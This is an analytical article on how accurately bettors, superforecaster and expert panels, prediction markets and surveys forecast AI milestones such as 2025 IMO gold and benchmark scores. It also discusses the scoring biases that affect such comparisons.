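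Negotiation also moves the terms away from what either side believes. Greg Colbourn bet €10,000 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027, but he says in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he would have been more comfortable with five years and accepted the shorter deadline to get the bet made. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and softened the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns.

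Winners have more reason than losers to publicise a bet. After the 2025 olympiad, Mikhail Samin reminded readers that he had bet in 2023, with more than 70% confidence, that AI would win gold by 2027. Failed offers are easier to forget. The programmer Victor Taelin said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI for proving theorems by the end of 2025, but it didn't. Christiano, Barnett and Besiroglu all conceded in public, however, so the bias towards publicising wins may be smaller among people who write their terms down.

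The timing of settlement creates another bias. Someone who bets that AI will reach a milestone can win on any day before the deadline, while the sceptic usually has to wait for the deadline to pass. Most of the bets that settle early will therefore be won by people who expected fast progress, even if the sceptics eventually win the majority. Brundage could in principle have won already, but Marcus cannot win before the end of 2027.

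## Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: one event forecast by every group

Superforecasters, experts, market traders and public bettors all gave a probability that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened at the 2025 olympiad, the last within the forecast period, held in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of Gemini. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

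Even some people close to the work had expected far less. In an announcement reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher recalled that his PhD adviser had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark, whose problems are much easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. A commenter in the thread said the gold medal "was obviously going to happen", but few of the forecasts recorded beforehand support that claim.

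### What the XPT panels expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The topics of its 172 questions included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known outcomes, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts.

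The olympiad question was in which year an AI would win gold. Three other questions were about how well AI would score on MATH, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
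| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters' Brier score on the olympiad is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both groups did very badly, since answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' lead looks larger on the logarithmic score, where they got −2.45 and the superforecasters got −3.77.

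The experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes are closely related, because language models improved faster than most people expected and this affected all four. Together they probably provide little more evidence than a single row of the table.

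The expert figure may also come from very few people. Only nine AI experts answered another XPT question, on when advanced AI would arrive. If a similar number answered the olympiad question, replacing two or three of them with other experts could have changed the result noticeably.

The XPT experts' forecast of 8.6% is some evidence about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was closer to the view of most specialists, which their bet had left unclear. Christiano had guessed that most AI academics would side with him, and the experts' figure was almost the same as his 8%. His low estimate seems to have been fairly typical for a specialist in 2022.

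Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The olympiad question is therefore some evidence about forecasts of AI, but it does not show that superforecasters are worse forecasters in general.

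### The price on Manifold

Manifold's main market on the subject followed the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet. It eventually attracted about 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million of trading. This is how its price moved:

| Date | Price of Yes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58% | 0.176 |
| Early 2022, after one trader's bet | 40% | 0.360 |
| July 2024, after DeepMind's silver-level result | 69% | 0.096 |
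| Winter 2024–25 | 85% to 91% | 0.023 to 0.008 |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 0.032 |
| By 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.303 |
| Just before OpenAI's announcement | 26% or 40%, according to different commenters | 0.548 or 0.360 |
| Just after OpenAI's announcement | 93% | 0.005 |

The market settled Yes, but its Brier score depends heavily on which day's price is used. The traders' forecasts look excellent in winter, but a few days before the announcement they may have been worse than a coin flip.

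The 2024 rise came in two jumps. Manifold records a 20-point gain alongside an online report, later retracted, that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, and a 30-point gain alongside the official announcement, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a forum thread about the news, gave the price at that point as 69%. The price before the news was therefore probably about 20%, or nearer 40% if the two recorded gains overlap.

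The fall in 2025 is harder to explain, because AI systems were improving at the time. Part of it came from clarification of the rules. In spring, Manifold's main market was at 82%, while a second Manifold market, which covered only the 2025 contest and had clearer terms, was at about 69%. One trader noticed the gap and asked how the main market would settle unclear cases. Christiano later posted his detailed terms for the bet. By July the main market was at 45% and the second was at 44%. The clarification probably accounts for about 12 points of the main market's fall, and the remaining drop of roughly 25 points occurred in both markets.

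Much of that shared fall seems to have come from doubt that any company would try. One commenter wrote that traders had put substantial weight on the "no one bothers" case, and that the price dropped from 50% to about 26% in a week because no lab had said it was making an attempt. Traders took the silence as bad news, but DeepMind was keeping quiet because the olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had been celebrated.

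Other traders had weaker reasons for betting No. One bought Ṁ500 of No after hearing the mathematician Terence Tao on a podcast, and suspected that Tao had inside information. Another guessed that people who propose olympiad problems would first test them on language models and rewrite any the models could solve. Someone replied that contestants have no access to these models, so the organisers had little reason to do this.

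Manifold cancelled a cash-prize version of the main market in December 2024, seven months before the contest. That version could have shown whether real stakes changed the forecast. Polymarket's real-money contract, recorded in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, is not a substitute because its rules depended on other organisations' prizes.

### Correcting for the date

Manifold's price on 12 July 2025 scores 0.303, against 0.835 for the XPT experts and 0.955 for the superforecasters. This comparison is unfair to the panels, who answered almost three years earlier. By then, the traders had seen DeepMind's silver-level result and the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone who updated on that news, including the panelists, would have raised their estimate.

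The right price to compare is Manifold's from June to October 2022, but no reliable record of it has been found. The size of the crowd's lead in 2022 is therefore unknown, and strictly speaking, the crowd may not have led.

Since the event happened, any Manifold price above 8.6% during the tournament would have beaten both panels. The price was 40% a few months before the tournament, and probably between 20% and 40% just before the silver-level result of July 2024. It could have dipped below 8.6% in between, but nothing suggests that it did. A price of 40% during the tournament would have scored 0.36, and one of 20% would have scored 0.64. A price in that range would reduce Manifold's lead over the experts from 0.53 to between 0.20 and 0.48.

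Shortly before the contest, a specialist writing for Epoch AI gave AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold if its results were released. This is roughly consistent with Manifold's 45%. A trader who agreed with the 70%, put the chance of release at 64% and ignored every other system would arrive at 45%.

The 70% forecast can't be scored, because the DeepMind system that won gold was a language model writing ordinary prose. The same writer thought language models would most likely solve about three problems. He gave a 5% chance that one would produce a truly creative solution or solve Problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, so this forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. He was more confident than the market that AI would reach gold, but he expected a different kind of system.

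### Whether the early price reflected judgement

If Manifold's price stayed near 40% through the summer of 2022, its traders scored far better than either panel. But they deserve credit for foresight only if they believed the chance was about 40%.

One trader moved the price from 58% to 40%. In a comment on Christiano's post, the trader called 58% a "steal on the merits" but complained that the bet would lock up the money for years. Another reader said the market behaved oddly at first. The cost of the bet depends on how many shares were in the market maker's pool. Under the formula Manifold later described, the bet would cost only about Ṁ37 with a pool that holds 100 Yes and 100 No shares when the price is 50%.

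Trading was much deeper by early 2025. According to the log of Manifold's main market, one person spent Ṁ5,000 on Yes and moved the price from 81% to 82%, and another bought Ṁ10,000 of No. The later prices therefore reflect serious disagreement among many people, while the early ones may reflect the views of a handful.

The complaint about locked-up money matters just as much, because the market had about 3.9 years to run. A trader who agrees with Christiano that the chance is 8%, and who could earn 5% a year on other bets, should keep buying No until Yes falls to 24%. If other bets would earn 12% a year, the trader should stop at about 41%. At that 12% rate, even someone who shared the superforecasters' 2.3% estimate would stop at 37%. A return of 12% a year is a modest target on a site where many questions settle within weeks.

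So once the market had opened at a high price, it could have stayed near 40% even if most of its users agreed with the panels. Some traders may well have thought 40% was right, but we can't conclude from the early price that Manifold's users foresaw the result in 2022. The XPT panels did not have this problem, because participants stated their probabilities directly and had no money tied up in the answer.

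By July 2025 the wait was short and trading was heavy, so neither a long wait nor thin trading explains the 45% price. It was a better measure of what traders believed than the similar 40% price in early 2022.

### Harder versions of the question

Manifold also had markets on more demanding versions of the milestone. These markets are useful because some of those versions were not achieved, which gives pessimistic forecasters a chance to score well.

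Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required an AI to match the best human score under the same time limits. The market was at 26%, with four traders betting a total of Ṁ135. Several students scored the full 42 points, seven more than either AI system, so the market should clearly have resolved No under its rules, but its settlement is unconfirmed. If it did resolve No, the 26% forecast has a Brier score of 0.068. With so few bets, the forecast is almost no evidence of what the wider crowd expected.

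Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required the system to be publicly available, or described in detail in a public paper, before the contest. Nineteen traders had bet a total of Ṁ1,933, and the price was 5%. The companies had announced their results by then, so the bettors were mostly forecasting how the market's rules would apply.

The traders were arguing about a new paper that reported solving enough problems for gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released before the contest, inside a program that repeatedly prompted and checked it. One trader, who admitted having a stake in the answer, objected that the researchers had given small hints on two problems and had not published their program beforehand. This market's settlement is also unconfirmed. A similar Manifold question about a "publicly accessible" AI settled No. If this one did too,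 the 5% price would have a Brier score of 0.0025, but it would deserve little credit because it was posted after the results were known.

Another crowd forecast shows how much a single requirement, that the AI be open-source, can change the date. In about February 2025, the median of 284 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026. Manifold's traders then put the probability of gold by any AI before the end of 2025 at around 91%. Metaculus users may have been doubtful mainly about open-source systems, rather than much more pessimistic about AI in general.

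### Why scoring only successes favours optimists

When an event happens, a higher forecast always gets a better Brier score, so a forecaster who answers 100% to everything gets a perfect score on every event that happens. Brier scoring rewards honest probabilities only if it also includes the events that didn't happen.

When forecasts are scored only on milestones that happened, a forecaster who gave the right odds scores much worse than one who gave odds that were too high. Suppose 20 milestones each have a 10% chance, and two of them happen. One forecaster gives each milestone 10%, and another gives each 50%. On the two that happened, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.25, where lower is better. Over all 20, the first scores 0.09 and the second still scores 0.25.

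The XPT's organisers wrote the olympiad question three years before anybody knew the answer, so they did not choose it for its outcome. The selection happens when people pick this result out of the 38 and use it to rank the groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that both superforecasters and experts expected too much progress in clean technology, and that the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

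The bias can arise without anyone intending it, as it did in Manifold's market on several olympiads. After the summer of 2025, Manifold had settled the answers for mathematics and informatics, both as Yes. Six others, including physics, chemistry and biology, were still open at prices from 31% to 58%. Successes settled first, as with the public wagers, so anyone who scored the market then would have found a 100% success rate.

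A fair test would need a series of similar events. If two forecasters give different probabilities to such a series, the one with the lower figure gets the better average Brier score when the events happen less often than the midpoint of the two figures. For olympiad gold, the midpoint of 2.3% and 8.6% is about 5.5%, so the superforecasters' 2.3% would score better if such milestones happen one time in 20, and worse if they happen one time in ten. A single success isn't enough to show which rate is right, although four surprises in the same direction make the lower rate harder to believe.

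More XPT questions will settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' Brier score on the question will be better than the experts' by 0.008. If he does, it will be worse by 0.152, a gap 19 times as large. The superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than the experts did, with a median date of 2060 rather than 2046.

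Manifold still scores better than the superforecasters even after adding the olympiad milestone that did not happen, an AI matching the best student. Such an AI would also reach the gold-medal score, so superforecasters who gave gold 2.3% could not consistently have given first place more than that. They would have scored at most 0.0005 on the first-place question, far better than Manifold's 0.068. But averaged over both questions, they would have scored about 0.48 and Manifold about 0.19, using its July 2025 price for gold. When everyone considers a milestone unlikely, its failure gives pessimists only a very small advantage, so it takes many such failures to make up for one bad miss. The two groups' forecasts also still differ in date.

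### A paper that suited the machines

The result depended partly on which six problems appeared in the 2025 olympiad. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of each olympiad problem. He rated the first five 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50, a level that Epoch AI calls "brutal". An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below.

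AI systems had already solved problems at this level. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Problem 3 is normally one of the hardest, but Epoch AI describes the 2025 one as a problem where the obvious approach works. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved it in an outside test that let the model choose the best of many attempts. The 5% forecast about Problems 3 and 6 failed so badly because the writer had in effect assumed that Problem 3 would be hard.

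The number of problems needed for gold varies too, because organisers set the cutoff so that about the top 8% of contestants win gold. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten years before 2025, while the other seven years required five.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck was involved. A system that always solves problems rated 30 or below and never solves harder ones would solve four problems on a typical paper, which earns gold about 30% of the time. On a lopsided paper like the one in 2025, which has come up in two of 26 years, it would solve five and win gold. Its overall chance of gold is about 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.30, or 35%. A forecaster who knew exactly what the system could do, but had not seen the problems, should have said 35% and would have had a Brier score of 0.42. Manifold's traders said 45% and got a better score of 0.303, but it would be hard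 to argue that they knew more than such a forecaster.

The real systems may have been stronger than the imaginary one, since the exam had no problems with difficulty ratings between 25 and 50. They were also reliable. Epoch AI points out that each could submit only one solution per problem, and that none of the five proofs had logical gaps. Earlier models had often found roughly the right approach to such problems but failed to write a complete proof.

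On a more ordinary exam, the same systems might have solved four problems and missed gold by a few points. The superforecasters' 2.3% would then have scored 0.0005 instead of 0.955, the experts' 8.6% would have scored 0.007, and Manifold's 45% would have scored worst, at 0.203. The ranking would have been reversed, even though the forecasts and the state of AI were the same.

Luck is a much weaker excuse for the panels' forecasts of the date. Two AI systems scored the full 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, so an unfavorable set of problems in 2025 would have delayed gold by only one year. On a yes-or-no question with a deadline, a one-year delay can change a forecaster's score from excellent to terrible. But the XPT asked participants for the year itself, and a forecaster who expected gold much later would have been almost as surprised by it in 2026 as in 2025.

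## Benchmark scores: open contests and surveys against the panels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmark scores measure forecasting accuracy more finely than Olympiad gold, which was a single yes-or-no event, because a predicted score of 60% can miss by two points or by thirty. Forecasts on several benchmarks can also settle in the same year.

### The Hypermind contest and its sequel

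In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Their worst miss was on MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published. At the time of the forecasts, AI systems solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that their forecasts were so high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% by the June 2022 deadline.

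Hypermind's entry form limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, but a gap of almost 38 points is too large for that to explain. Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. He based this on informal conversations, so he invited specialists to register forecasts for June 2023 and published his own.

This time MATH reached 69.6%, and MMLU, the general-knowledge test, reached 86.4%. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters gave a reasonable range for MATH but again forecast far too low a score on MMLU.

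The XPT panels had forecast 2024 scores, which nobody knew yet, so Steinhardt judged their forecasts against what Metaculus users expected in mid-2023. A result should have only a 5% chance of exceeding a well-calibrated 95th percentile. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. They gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, and 30% for MMLU. Steinhardt therefore ranked Metaculus users and himself first, then the XPT experts, then the superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

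That ranking covers only two benchmarks, its author was one of the contestants, and another contestant supplied the standard of comparison for the XPT. The XPT's later results at least support the ranking's order of experts and superforecasters. Steinhardt changed his mind about experts but saw a selection effect, since experts willing to register a forecast are probably better forecasters than those who only talk. He also noticed that the superforecasters' first 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they didn't know that Minerva had already scored 50%. The experts may have done better simply because they knew about that score.

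### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader tournament from Metaculus, also with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had been resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not consistently too high or too low, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as technology companies' market values, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

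One reading is that AI improved on tests faster than people expected while its wider effects lagged. Prieto doubts that some of the other indicators measure AI progress. The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, consists mostly of machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

Forecasters found these questions hard. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher is better on this version of the score, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

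In 2023 an outside analysis put the Metaculus crowd's Brier score on yes-or-no AI questions at 0.237 and called this "near chance", since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the analysis had used only some of the questions. On all 64, the crowd scored 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Metaculus also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right. Because many of the questions were close calls, even that crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

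The reply refutes the "near chance" claim, but 0.25 is an easy score to beat. If 29% of the questions had settled Yes, someone who answered 29% to every one would also have scored about 0.21. The evidence from 88 numerical questions is stronger. For these, Metaculus averaged the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts that a numerical forecast implies, such as whether a benchmark score will be 40% or less. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible answers.

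### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey asked about five benchmarks, four risk ratings, company revenue and public concern as of the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The organisers recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and got 421 respondents.

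Epoch AI reports that 73% of the respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
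|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the system starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.

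The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after. With a different mix of early and late answers, the combined median would have been less accurate.

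The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The survey also listed 35% as the best score to date, when a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew companies tuned their models for it. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to almost 13 points.

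Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, with an average of 81%. That is good calibration, but only 127 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents.

### Risk ratings, revenue and public concern

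On the risk questions, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question never resolved.

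The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. That average includes the weapons question, which Binksmith and colleagues planned in May 2025 to leave unsettled because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without it, the average would have been 0.14, which is better than answering 50% each time.

The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, which explains some of the miss. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the result.

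Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about as many as named education or crime in April 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

These errors differ from those in the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated benchmarks and somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

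### Market prices on the same benchmarks

Manifold copied the survey's questions, including the rule that AI Digest's figure would decide the result, and offered both play-money and cash-prize versions. When it closed its cash-prize section in February 2025, it settled those markets at their current prices, which recorded traders' estimates on 12 and 13 February. For example, traders in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50%.

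The table converts these prices into medians, assuming that the probability within each range of scores is evenly spread. The last two rows are not true matches. One is Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, which had separate rules and whose price dates from July. The other uses Kalshi prices from May 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, as reproduced in Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?*

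| Benchmark and date | Survey median | Market median | Result | Chance traders gave the correct range | True match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 20% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 86% | 80.9% | 24% | Yes |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 81% | 82% | 20% | Yes |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 74% | 72.6% | 21% | Yes |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 56% | 40.7% | 12% | Yes |
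| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (July price) | 40% | 54% | 40.7% | 56% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2026 | Not asked | 62% | Open | – | No |

The market median was closer to the result than the survey median on three of the five matched benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages, the market missed by an average of about 6 points and the survey by about 10. But the February traders had more information, since they all knew about o3 and a third of the survey respondents had answered before it was announced.

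These markets were also tiny. The most impressive of them, Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, had seven traders. On average, traders gave the correct range a 19% chance, compared with the 16% it would have received if the probability had been split equally among the ranges. Their medians were good, but they had very little idea how far off those medians might be.

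One market, Manifold's on RE-Bench, has a price from the weeks when the survey was open. On 10 January 2025, it implied a median of 1.28, based on bets by four traders. The survey's forecast of 1.1 was much closer to the result of 1.13.

More trading did not bring steady improvement. By late October, the play-money version of the FrontierMath market had 113 traders, who gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the correct range of 40% to 45%. That was reasonable at the time, since Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported a best single-run score of 29%. In early December, traders in Manifold's other FrontierMath market still gave a 45% chance to a score below 40%. By the middle of the month, they were almost certain it would be higher.

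Real-money traders bet more on benchmarks, but on thresholds the survey did not ask about. One contract, listed in Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*, drew $155,000. Another, on whether Google's Gemini 3 would reach 40% on Humanity's Last Exam by 31 January 2026, drew $510,000 from 1,052 traders, according to Struct. Gemini 3 probably fell just short, since Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38.3% on another leaderboard two days after the deadline.

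Kalshi's threshold markets should allow a better comparison once they settle, but their May prices are inconsistent. They show a 21% chance of a score of at least 75% on Humanity's Last Exam and a 0% chance of at least 70%. Any system that scores 75% has also passed 70%, so the 0% must be an error or a missing price.

### Which score counts

The precision of a benchmark forecast depends on the rules for scoring the benchmark. Under AI Digest's rules, a system could not spend more on computing than it would cost to pay a human for the same result. Eli Lifland, who made the survey's settlement decisions, therefore had to decide how much of o3's FrontierMath score to accept. In a comment on Manifold, he estimated what o3 and human mathematicians would each cost at different scores. He first calculated that the costs would be equal at a score of 16%, then changed this to 24% after revising his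 guess about what OpenAI had spent.

The tests also changed. OSWorld's developers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025. One trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* found that a Claude model scored 28% on the old version and about 36% on the new one, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to 31%. Lifland had said he would settle the question on the original version as best he could. The market settled at 70% to 80%, following AI Digest's figure. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the original seven tasks.

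MATH had a similar problem in 2023. Within weeks of the 69.6% result, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. The benchmark's rules excluded calculators, but some forecasters thought the higher score should count. The gap between the two scores is larger than most of the forecast errors in the AI Digest survey.

### Whether a shorter range explains the survey's results

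The survey asked about events 11 to 13 months away, whereas the XPT panels forecast two or more years ahead. A shorter range should help, but Hypermind's forecasters were looking even less far ahead in 2021 when they expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. Prieto also compared questions less than a year ahead with questions roughly two years ahead and found no sign that accuracy depended on the range.

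Another short-range forecast failed in 2026. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* put the chance of a score of at least 80% on the benchmark's hardest problems at 13% in February and about 16% in May. By mid-June, traders on another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put it at 98.9%.

Forecasts become accurate when very little time is left. The last estimates on Metaculus's copies of the survey questions were 42.4% for FrontierMath, 82.6% for Cybench and 81.8% for SWE-bench Verified, all within two points of the results. These late estimates mostly reflected scores that companies had already published. In February 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath among 15 Metaculus forecasters was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

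### Whether following AI closely explains them

People who follow AI are less likely to miss an existing result, as the superforecasters did with Minerva. Some evidence suggests they also have a wider advantage. Prieto compared the tournament with an earlier Metaculus series, in which strong forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on numerical questions, against 0.70 in the tournament. However, the earlier series had only 11 such questions, and they may have been easier. In the AI Digest survey, three named staff members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on the Cybench and public concern questions.

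Other people who follow AI closely also made poor forecasts. In February 2025, ten forecasters from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team gave a median forecast of 94.2% for SWE-bench Verified. The result was 80.9%, closer to the survey's forecast of 88%. The scenario *AI 2027*, by members of the AI Futures Project, predicted 85% on the same benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later.

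Nobody put the survey's questions to superforecasters or the general public, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with the experts'. The nearest comparison is a LEAP question from spring 2026 about how long a software task AI could reliably complete by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Any advantage experts may have in forecasting a few months ahead made little difference to their forecast on this question.

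The survey may have done well more because of the year it covered than because of its range or its respondents. Benchmark scores in 2025 rose at roughly the pace people expected after o3, though some forecasts were too high and others too low. In 2026 scores rose faster. Cotra, who had done very well the year before, expected about 80% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers by the end of 2026. By mid-June, Manifold's traders were 99% sure of at least that score.

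## Unsolved mathematics and company revenue: markets against the newer expert panels

Differences in date and wording weaken most of the comparisons between forecasters so far. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem among its own members by asking experts, superforecasters and the public identical questions in the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, started LEAP in June 2025. One of the panel's first questions was about unsolved mathematics, and AI has since done far more in that area than most people in any group expected.

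### Who answers LEAP's questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The public sample is mostly people who had put a lot of work into the institute's earlier studies, and the organisers weight their answers to match the US population.

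Each survey has five or six questions. The organisers planned one survey a month for at least three years, but the Forecasting Research Institute published results from the eighth in June 2026, so the surveys have been closer to six or seven weeks apart. The eighth survey was the first to repeat an earlier question, so the two sets of answers can be compared to see how the panel's views have changed.

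LEAP's experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part and its superforecasters up to $1,000, and accurate forecasts can win extra prizes. This gives the panelists more reason to be careful than most survey respondents have. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

About 28% of the experts who replied had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.

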